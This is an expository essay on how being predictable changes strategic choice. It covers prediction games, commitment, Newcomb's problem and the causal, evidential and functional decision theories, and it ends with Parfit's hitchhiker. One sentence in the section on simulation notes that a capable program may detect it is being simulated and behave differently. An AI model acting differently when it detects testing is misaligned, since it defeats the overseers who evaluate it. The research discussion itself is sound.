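# How being predictable to others changes an agent's strategic position

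## What it means to be predicted, and how prediction changes a game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Game theorists usually assume that players decide independently. Each player can work out what the others have reason to do, but has no other information about what they will do. A smaller body of work in game theory and the philosophy of decision drops that assumption. It deals with a *predictor*, a player who forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast, and a *predicted agent*, the player whose choice the predictor forecasts.

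People often have to act on a prediction of what someone else will do. A lender decides whether to make a loan before the borrower decides whether to repay it, and a goalkeeper often uses a penalty taker's run-up to choose which way to dive before the ball is kicked. Being easy to predict helps an honest borrower but hurts a penalty taker.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. A payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome, counting everything the player cares about. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) uses the game in the table below to model the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 agreement. Each cell gives Iran's payoff first and Israel's second, from 4 for the best outcome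 down to 1 for the worst.

| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran does not develop weapons | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Iran develops weapons | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

A *best response* is the option that gives a player the best result, given what the others do. If Iran does not develop weapons, Israel's best response is to hold off (4 against 2). If Iran does, Israel's best response is to attack (3 against 1). Iran's best response is to develop weapons in either case, so developing them is its *dominant option*, the one that is best for it whatever the other players do. Israel has no dominant option. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. This table has one, the bottom-right cell, where Iran develops weapons and Israel attacks. Both countries prefer the top-left cell, where Iran does not develop weapons and Israel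 holds off, but Iran could then do better by developing them.

Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, spells out an assumption in the words "changing only its own". Suppose Mary picks one strategy and the others expected her to. Nash's test assumes they would still have expected that strategy if she had picked a different one, but perfect predictors would have expected whatever she picked. Against a perfect predictor, Iran would have to compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, 3 against 2, and would lose its advantage from developing weapons.

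### How one player can foresee another

The most direct way to predict an agent is to run it in advance. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes the pure case, in which the predictor makes a replica of a person, puts it in a replica of the person's predicament, and sees what it does. This is a thought experiment for people but feasible for software. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate another whose source code it has. They note that this can fail because the other side may hand over fake code or change the code afterwards, and because a capable program may detect that it is being simulated and behave differently.

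A player with the source code can also analyse it without running it, for instance by looking for a proof that the program will cooperate. Such full access is rare. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) mention two weaker and more realistic forms of knowledge in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. One system may be able to query another without seeing its internals, or may know only that both belong to the same family of AI models.

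People have no source code to show, but others can predict them from their character. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observes that other motorists keep their distance from taxi drivers because they know taxi drivers don't mind dents and scratches. Motorists who know this settled disposition can predict how a driver will act without knowing the driver's thoughts at that moment, even in situations the driver has not yet met.

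Two agents who reason alike can predict each other without any inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe two people who reason in exactly the same way and sit in separate rooms, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other person gets nothing. Each can tell what the other will do from their own decision. Lewis's replica is a similar case, because he allows it to run before, during or after the real choice, and a replica that runs afterwards is more like a second copy of the agent than a forecast.

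### Three decision theories, and the word "acausal"

Philosophers have proposed three main views of how an agent should choose when it knows that another player has predicted its choice or will choose alike. According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should weigh only what its act would cause. One twin's act has no effect on the other's, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does, so each should defect. According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. One twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too, so each should cooperate. According to *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares put forward, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Both twins run the same procedure,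 so each should have it output "cooperate". The three views agree when an act is correlated only with what it causes, but they disagree when somebody predicts or resembles the agent. Philosophers have long debated which view is right in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

*Acausal reasoning* means choosing with regard to what others do because they predict or resemble you, even though your choice does not cause theirs. An article on the forum LessWrong describes an extreme case, in which two agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other still do each other favours because each can predict how the other decides. This requires no signal between them and nothing travelling backward in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too,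 though pressing the keys of the first does nothing to the second. Ordinary causes explain everything each calculator does, and the answers match because both work out the same sum. A fault in either calculator weakens the match without removing it.

### The prediction game

Brams and Kilgour work out how accurate a forecast must be to change what the predicted agent should do, in games with two players and two options each. The predicted agent chooses between s1 and s2, and the predictor chooses between t1 and t2, where t1 is the best response to s1 and t2 is the best response to s2. The predictor must not have a dominant option, since a forecast is no use to a player who has one. The predictor forecasts s1 or s2 and picks the best response to the forecast. The predicted agent then chooses without knowing the forecast, but it does know the *accuracy* p, the probability that the forecast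 matches its choice.

Write a11 for the predicted agent's payoff when s1 meets t1, a12 when s1 meets t2, and so on. If the agent chooses s1, the predictor has foreseen it with probability p and played t1, and has otherwise played t2. The expected payoffs are therefore:

- for s1: p·a11 + (1−p)·a12
- for s2: p·a22 + (1−p)·a21

Subtract the second from the first, and s1 turns out to be at least as good as s2 when

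p·(a11 − a22) ≥ (1−p)·(a21 − a12).

On the left is what the agent gains by having the predictor correctly foresee s1 instead of s2. On the right is what s2 would gain over s1 when the forecast is wrong. If both differences are positive, the agent should choose s1 once p reaches the threshold

p* = (a21 − a12) / [(a21 − a12) + (a11 − a22)].

If only one of the differences is positive, the same option is better at every accuracy p. If both are negative, the rule reverses and s1 is better only below the threshold.

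Brams and Kilgour apply the formula to a table they call game 46. The predicted agent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| s2 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

Without prediction, no cell is stable. From the top left, the row player wants to move to s2, the column player then wants t2, the row player goes back to s1, and the column player returns to t1. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and average 2.5 each. If the column player can predict the row player's choice with accuracy p, the row player's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1−p) = 2 + p from s1 and p + 4(1−p) = 4 − 3p from s2. These are equal at p = 1/2, so s1 is the better choice whenever the prediction is more accurate than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, the row player can expect 2.9 and the column player 3.7, both more than they would get by choosing at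 random.

The accuracy a predictor needs depends on how much the agent values each outcome, not only on how it ranks them. If the predicted agent values its best outcome at 9 instead of 4, and its other payoffs stay at 3, 2 and 1, its ranking is the same as before. But s2 now pays p + 9(1−p) = 9 − 8p, which is less than 2 + p only when p exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. The payoff from choosing s2 against a mistaken forecast has more than doubled, so the agent will pass it up only if mistakes are rarer.

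The effect of being predictable also depends on who predicts whom. If the row player forecasts the column player under the original payoffs, t1 pays the column player 2 when foreseen and 4 when not, while t2 pays 1 when foreseen and 3 when not. So t1 is better by exactly 1 at every accuracy p, and Brams and Kilgour likewise find that p doesn't affect this player's choice. It does affect the payoff, which is 4 − 2p and falls to 2 under perfect prediction, below the 2.5 from playing at random. In the same game, being perfectly predictable raises the row player's payoff from 2.5 to 3 but lowers the column player's from 2.5 to 2.

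In the table for Iran and Israel, the threshold is 3/4. Above it, the calculation favours not developing weapons, although developing them is Iran's dominant option. A causal decision theorist would object that Israel has already made its forecast, and that Iran does better by developing weapons whatever the forecast was. Brams and Kilgour stipulate that the predicted agent chooses by the expected payoffs above. They suggest that Israeli intelligence was good enough, and that Iran knew it. The model fits the history only loosely, since nobody measured p, and Brams and Kilgour think that economic sanctions, which the table leaves out, were a major factor in the settlement.

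The model needs two further conditions. First, p has to hold for each option separately. If 90% of a population choose s1, a predictor who always forecasts s1 is right 90% of the time but wrong about everyone who chooses s2, so its record gives no reason to choose s1. Second, the predictor has to act on its forecast. A predictor who knew the agent's payoffs could repeat the calculation, conclude that the agent will choose s1, and play t1 regardless of the evidence. The agent would then do better with s2. Brams and Kilgour avoid this problem by supposing that the forecast rests on intelligence about the agent's behaviour, and that perhaps only the agent knows its own payoffs.

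### Moving first in plain view

When p = 1, the terms for mistaken forecasts drop out, and the predicted agent compares a11 with a22, its payoffs in the two cells where the predictor has given the best response. A player who moves first makes the same comparison if the opponent sees the move before replying. In game 46, the row player would open with s1 and get 3. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simulation. If a subsidy makes simulating profitable in itself, the simulator always does it, and the simulated player is in the position of a first mover. They assume that the simulation reveals even the result of a coin toss, so the simulated player cannot hide its move by randomising.

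Economists had studied the player who moves first since Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934. Schelling showed that a player can acquire that position by giving up freedom of choice. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Its example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the true value, so he would not believe a plain refusal to go higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a *commitment*, a restriction on one's own future choice that others can observe or foresee. It works only by changing what the seller expects,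 so it is useless if the seller doesn't know about it.

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he had not read. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he calls the power to commit oneself equivalent to having the first move. He adds that in a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player wants to hide its choice and may randomise to do so. When the players' interests partly coincide, a player often wants the other side to anticipate its choice correctly.

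People seem to reason like first movers even when nobody can predict them. In *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014) tested whether players choose as though the other player will anticipate whatever they choose and make the best reply to it. Choices in two experiments on games with three options each were consistent with this, though players tended to use other rules when this reasoning led to a low payoff.

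Being predicted differs from moving first in that a first mover's act causes the reply. If the row player in game 46 opened with s2 instead of s1, the column player would see it and answer with t2. A predicted agent's choice has no such effect, because the predictor settles on a column without seeing the row. Suppose the forecast was s1 and the column is t1. The row player would now get 4 instead of 3 by switching to s2. A first mover never faces this temptation, because there is no reply yet to take advantage of. Schelling's buyer has a $5,000 forfeit to hold him to his word, but a predicted agent may have only its own way of making decisions. A good predictor will forecast s1 only for an agent that would still choose s1 with the column already fixed.

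## Newcomb's problem: should a predicted agent act on the prediction?

Newcomb's problem is hard because the agent is tempted to switch after the predictor has made its forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this except the forecast, and nothing it does now can change the contents.

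| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

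### How accurate the predictor must be

Newcomb's predictor has no payoffs of its own and simply follows a rule. From the agent's side, though, the problem has the same form as Brams and Kilgour's prediction game, and the same sum applies. With accuracy p, one-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor was wrong, which comes to $1,000 + (1−p) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when

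p × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1−p) × 1,000,000, that is, when p > 0.5005.

At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The break-even accuracy is close to 50% because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. For a certain prize S and an uncertain prize L, it is (L + S)/(2L), which rises to 55% if L is only ten times S. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) thinks Nozick was mistaken and that many people would still take one.

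The predictor need not be equally good at forecasting both choices. Lewis showed in 1979 that the case for one-boxing depends on the average of its accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers. In an awkward example from Neal, the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The average is 55%, so the expected payoff is still higher for taking one box, although a one-boxer has an 80% chance of getting nothing.

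A predictor's good record is also not enough unless it applies to the agent who is choosing. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor is right 99% of the time and asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so an evidential decision theorist would also tell her to take both.

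### The arguments for two boxes and for one

Two-boxers start from the fact that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is therefore the dominant option, and the agent can see this without knowing p. A friend who could see into the opaque box would hope that the agent takes both, whatever was inside. The agent can work out what the friend would advise without hearing it.

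The philosopher John Pollock, whose argument Neal retells, imagines that the predictor works from a gene that inclines people to one choice or the other. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant it has. It would then take both boxes whatever the result, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. Pollock concludes that the agent should take both boxes now and save the $500. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. The agent's choice is evidence about the contents before the test but not after it, so the agent can choose differently before and after without being inconsistent.

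One-boxers reason that since nearly everyone who took one box became a millionaire and nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000, the agent has no reason to think itself an exception. An onlooker who saw the agent reach for one box would bet heavily that it was full, and the agent has the same evidence.

Dominance alone does not justify two-boxing either. A student could use dominance to argue against studying, since she will either pass her exam or fail it, and in either case she would rather not have studied. This is clearly a mistake, but the two camps disagree about which connection between studying and passing a rational agent should care about. Causal decision theorists object that studying helps cause a pass. Evidential decision theorists object only that students who study are more likely to pass, and the same objection applies to two-boxing, since one-boxers are more likely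 to find a full box.

Each camp can cite a case where the other's theory seems to give the wrong answer. The case against EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence that one has the lesion, so a simple reading of EDT says to abstain. Almost nobody accepts that, since abstaining does not remove the lesion. Defenders of EDT answer that a smoker can already feel the craving, which is itself the evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence and the smoker may as well enjoy it.

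Neal changes the story to block this answer. In his version everyone craves cigarettes equally, and the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a way of deciding that leads them to smoke. Before they decide, people therefore have no feeling that indicates whether they have the lesion. Neal thinks one should still smoke. The change brings the case closer to Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants the money equally and people differ only in how they decide. Ahmed finds it absurd to suppose that a lesion acts on a decision rule, at least in the usual story, where the lesion also causes smoking in people who have never heard of the problem.

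Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem is a difficult case for CDT. The transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 or nothing. After choosing, but before opening either box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
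|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, both theories tell the agent to bet "right" after it has chosen its boxes. But whichever boxes it took, a different plan would have paid $50 more regardless of the forecast. Two-boxers tell one-boxers that they could have done better, and the same objection applies here to causal decision theorists. Neal's defence is that nobody could realistically set up this problem.

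### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that an agent should consider what would happen if it performed each act. They reply that if a good predictor chooses to reward irrational people, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the two-boxer never had a chance at the million, because the box was already empty at the time of the choice. A fair comparison would give a one-boxer and a two-boxer boxes with the same contents, and the two-boxer would then leave with $1,000 more.

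Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, was a two-boxer and agreed with this reply. He asked whether one-boxers must accept it too, as they would if a predictor could play the same trick on them. So he imagined a predictor who announces that from now on it will leave the million only for people who make a choice EDT recommends against. Every assumption about what EDT recommends against then leads to a contradiction. If it recommends against taking one box, the million goes to one-boxers, so taking one box is evidence of getting the million and EDT recommends it after all. If it recommends against taking both, the million goes to two-boxers, and EDT recommends taking both. If it recommends against neither, there is never a million and taking both is better by $1,000, so EDT does recommend against taking one box.

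A predictor can therefore reward choices that CDT condemns even when the agent expects the reward, but it can reward choices that EDT condemns only when the agent doesn't. Lewis called the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently go on believing that being poorer proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently go on believing that it does. A one-boxer might count it in EDT's favour that nobody can openly exploit it in this way, but would then be assuming that the right test of a choice is how rich one can expect to be given that one makes it, which is the point in dispute.

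Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad rule, as when a predictor pays people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but they deny that Newcomb's problem does this. Its predictor responds only to what the agent will decide, not to how the agent decides, so an agent with any decision theory can get the million by predictably taking one box. They accept that agents have no say in which decision procedure they have, but think agents do have a say in what they do.

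### How functional decision theory arrives at one box

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a CDT agent that is offered a binding contract before the forecast. It would sign a contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse a contract never to smoke in the lesion case, because signing would have no effect on the lesion. Their theory, FDT, is meant to recommend one-boxing and smoking without any contract.

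Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate because it has a good model of an FDT agent's decision process. If the process concludes "one box", the model has very probably reached the same conclusion, so the box is 99% likely to be full and the choice has an expected value of $990,000. If the process concludes "both boxes", the box is 99% likely to be empty and the expected value is $11,000, so the agent takes one box. An EDT agent would use the same figures. The two theories disagree in the lesion case because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning. The FDT agent smokes because it gives cancer the same probability whether it smokes or not.

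To apply functional decision theory (FDT), the agent has to suppose that its decision process gives an output that it does not in fact give. A deterministic process has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", the statement that it is "both boxes" is false in the same way as a wrong answer to a sum. Ordinary logic can't identify what would change if the statement were true, because every statement follows from a contradiction. FDT therefore needs a rule for which other facts to change along with the imagined output and which to keep fixed. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that no satisfactory theory of this kind yet existed.

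They find that the older theories also have trouble with acts that will not happen. An evidential decision theorist works out how likely each outcome is given an act, but that probability is undefined if the agent is certain not to perform the act. A causal decision theorist imagines changing the act while leaving alone everything it doesn't cause. With two identical programs, this means imagining an impossible case in which one cooperates while the other defects.

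FDT's missing rule matters most when the predictor falls somewhere between a copy of the agent and something as crude as a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems depend on the same function when both compute it. A simulation of the agent clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a table of past choices by people of the agent's age and education does. If the table doesn't qualify, an FDT agent should treat a forecast based on it like the lesion and take both boxes.

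### The other prisoner as a predictor

Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, which uses Newcomb's prizes, each prisoner can take or leave $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. Neither prisoner can affect whether he gets the million. Each therefore faces Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction.

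Lewis then argues that this difference doesn't matter. Nobody has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process that the choice cannot affect and whose result would be good evidence about the choice. The replica described earlier would do, and an average accuracy above 0.5005 is enough. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect, but he thinks that anyone who one-boxes against a reliable enough predictor should also cooperate with a partner who is similar enough. He also uses the result to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

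Under EDT, cooperating can be the right choice even when one person's choice is only weak evidence about another's. In an example with these payoffs, Neal supposes that an agent knows as much about how people like itself behave as if it had watched a number of them, half of whom cooperated. Its own choice then counts as one more observation. Under EDT, the agent should cooperate unless its earlier knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 observations or more, because one more would then barely change its estimate of how likely the other person is to cooperate.

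Neal denies that the prisoner's dilemma is the same as Newcomb's problem, because the other prisoner's choice predicts this agent's choice no better than it predicts that of anyone else of the same type. He compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. It fills everybody's box if most of the population would take one box, and nobody's box otherwise. Participants know, for example, that 80% of them choose alike, but not which way. Someone who thinks of herself as typical and takes one box should be 80% confident that it is full, so EDT favours one box here too. But all the boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore works only if there are several populations and one compares people across them.

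Soares and Fallenstein consider identical programs from the programmer's position. A programmer who could change one program after it was copied should make it defect, since the other would stay the same, but a programmer writing the code that both will run should make it cooperate. They conclude that a program facing its exact copy should cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree about what the programmer should do and still deny that this settles what the program should do once it is running. A later section covers programs that can read each other's code.

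### When the agent may be the simulation

Causal decision theorists can also justify taking only one box if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent in enough detail that the simulation has the same thoughts. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the real one or the simulated one, whose choice determines the forecast. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had both proposed this argument by 2006.

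If the agent is the real one, taking only the opaque box loses $1,000, as before. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the real agent $1,000,000. With a probability of one half for each, the advantage of one-boxing is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

This calculation uses only what the choice causes, so a CDT agent should take one box. The agent doesn't need to think it half likely that it is a simulation, because the expected gain from taking one box outweighs the expected loss at any probability above 1 in 1,001.

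The argument depends on two assumptions that people may reject. One is that a simulation could have experiences like the agent's. Someone who is sure that no computation could be conscious can be sure of being the real agent, and under CDT should then take both boxes. The other is that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from the boxes, so it would have no reason to take only one. Neal thinks such selfishness would be bizarre in a being that has the real agent's thoughts and can't rule out being that agent.

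Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The agent then does best to take one box with a probability of about 99.98% and otherwise take both, because one simulation that takes both boxes won't change the majority, and the real agent occasionally gets the extra $1,000. The gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it shows that the real agent and its simulations should not be treated as a single person whose choices must all match.

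An imperfect predictor may not always simulate the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that is 75% accurate because it tosses a coin to decide whether to run a simulation. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads it fills the box at random. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails. Philosophers disagree about what an agent in this position should believe. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each outcome by the number of choices the agent makes, which raises that chance to 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff either way, by $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

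The same construction works for any accuracy p above one half if the predictor simulates the agent with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise fills the box at random. There are then, on average, 2p − 1 simulated choices for every real one. A thirder who follows CDT should take one box when (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. EDT has the same threshold, and a halfer's is slightly higher, at about 0.501.

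Cooper and colleagues ask how far this agreement extends. They compare CDT with the policy that an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, the idea behind updateless choice in the next section, and they judge that policy as an evidential decision theorist would. What matters in their analysis is how the other party's behaviour varies with the agent's probability of choosing each option. They find that:

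- If the relation is a polynomial of a certain kind, one can describe the other party exactly as running some number of simulations of the agent. The best policy is then always one that CDT permits, given a generalised form of the thirder's beliefs.
- If the relation is continuous, a series of simulation models can come as close to it as one likes, and some series of policies that CDT permits in those models approaches the best policies.
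- If the relation is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, the agent can assign itself suitable beliefs directly, without imagining any particular simulations.

In one example, a woman's twin must cooperate on two separate occasions for her cooperation to count. The twin behaves as if, each time, she ran three simulations of the woman, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated choices and one real one, so the woman should give herself only a 1/7 chance of being real.

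Their results have limits. If the other party's behaviour jumps as the agent's probabilities change, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about who one is will always reconcile CDT with the best policy. Nozick's own predictor has such a jump, because it leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random, however small the chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues also assume that separate simulations randomise independently, and they show that their results depend on this assumption. Even where the method works, it shows only that CDT permits the best policy, and CDT may also permit other policies.

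### A predictor that someone could build

Neal's August 2026 paper is largely about how a real predictor could work. He believes that forecasting people with 99.99% accuracy would require simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. Software is easier to predict, because a predictor could copy a program running on an ordinary computer, run the copy in the same artificial surroundings and get a perfect forecast. Neal leaves open whether the right choice for a program is the same as for a person.

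To predict people, he proposes a predictor that sorts them into categories and knows how often members of each category take one box. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice of a person's group, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger group, it correctly predicts 77% of each.

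To get the figures, the predictor would have to run trials in which it lied to participants about its accuracy, adjusting the claimed accuracy until it matched what the predictor could achieve. Neal admits that this would be expensive and unethical, but it involves nothing fantastic. Participants also can't know both their own category and how the predictor treats it, or they could work out the likely contents of the box before choosing.

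Neal argues that people facing this predictor should take both boxes. He imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families where the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership, library records or bowling scores, but the participants don't know which. If a participant knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would see that taking both boxes was better, just as smoking is better in the lesion case. Since she would reach the same answer for every possible connection, Neal concludes that taking both boxes is also better when she doesn't know the connection.

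An evidential decision theorist can refuse that last step, for the reason Ahmed gave about the gene test. Neal's argument therefore leaves the dispute open, but it weakens one familiar argument for one-boxing. Many people feel sure they should take one box when they imagine a predictor that is almost never wrong. If Neal is right that only a simulation could be so accurate, CDT also recommends one box in that case, and their confidence gives us little reason to one-box when the predictor is right 80% of the time by consulting library records.

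A predictor might also have a detailed but non-conscious model of how someone reasons. Neal would treat this predictor like the one who uses categories and take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent should identify with anything that will reliably act as the agent does, even a forecast in somebody's mind. On that view, the simulation argument would also apply here.

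### What people do when they believe they have been predicted

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money and 1,305 people in four online studies. Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. The experimenters told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that the prediction had determined what was in Box B. They didn't say how accurate the system was, and no system actually made any predictions. A control group had the same boxes, but a random device decided what was in Box B.

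In Study 1, 41 of 100 people in the AI group took only Box B, against 26 of 100 in the control group. In Study 2, which had 601 participants, 45.0% of those who were simply told of an AI took only Box B, as did 42.0% of those who first chatted with one about their decisions, against 15.3% in both control groups. Across the two studies, mentioning AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39. Everyone who left Box A behind lost $1. They could have earned $4 if the supposed prediction meant Box B was full, or $1 if it meant the box was empty, so average earnings fell by 10.7% in the first case and 42.9% in the second.

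EDT doesn't seem to explain these one-boxers' choices, given their stated beliefs about the AI's accuracy. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT favors taking Box B alone only if the accuracy is above (3 + 1)/(2 × 3), or 2/3. Participants in the two AI groups of Study 2 put it at 62.1% and 62.9% on average. At 62%, taking Box B alone has an expected value of $1.86 and taking both has an expected value of $2.14, so an evidential decision theorist with the average belief should take both. Naito and Shirado also found no significant difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers believed about the AI's accuracy, which is evidence against the one-boxers having much more confidence in it than the average participant.

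One-boxers seem to differ from two-boxers in treating the choice they are about to make as linked to the prediction. A statistical model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than evidential reasoning alone, and clearly better than causal reasoning alone. Some participants' explanations follow neither theory. A few said they took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict the safe option and wanted to do the opposite. If they had been right, Box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing. Some people also one-boxed when a random device filled the box, so confusion or a taste for gambling probably explains some of the one-boxing in the AI groups too.

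An older experiment gave participants a stronger reason to take one box. Neal reports that Shafir and Tversky (1992) offered 40 people a box that might hold 250 points, either alone or together with a box that held 20, and told them that a computer program had predicted their choice. They also told participants that 92% of people who took one box had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, taking one box yields 230 points on average and taking both yields 62.5. One box was the choice of 65% of participants. The program did not exist in that experiment either, and the points were worth only about a dollar.

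In Study 3, Naito and Shirado asked 303 people to imagine situations such as deciding whether to attend a second job interview when the first company has already made its decision by predicting whether they would. With no prediction, 10.6% gave up the extra option, such as the second interview, compared with 26.7% when an AI had made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert had. The effect is therefore not limited to AI predictions.

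In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's supposed prediction after each one. Half were always told it had predicted "one box", and their rate of one-boxing stayed steady. The other half were always told "both boxes", and their rate fell, though 30.6% still took one box in the last round. That is twice the rate in Study 2's control groups, even though every one-boxer in this group had seen the AI predict that choice wrongly and had earned nothing from it. As more people switched to two boxes, the share of correct predictions across both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI was not actually predicting anything.

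In *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) gave language models some questions with answers that all decision theorists accept and others on which CDT and EDT disagree. The models differed widely in which theory they favoured, but their leanings were consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour EDT. The models tested are now at least two years old, and newer ones may answer differently.

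## Parfit's hitchhiker: keeping a promise to someone who could read your intentions

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor has forecast, whereas in Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent already knows that the forecast was favourable and has received the benefit. The agent only has to decide whether to pay for it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there and promises her a large reward for taking him home, which he can't pay until they arrive. A blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he knows that he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't do it. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. He would have done better as someone who keeps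 promises even when that is worse for him.

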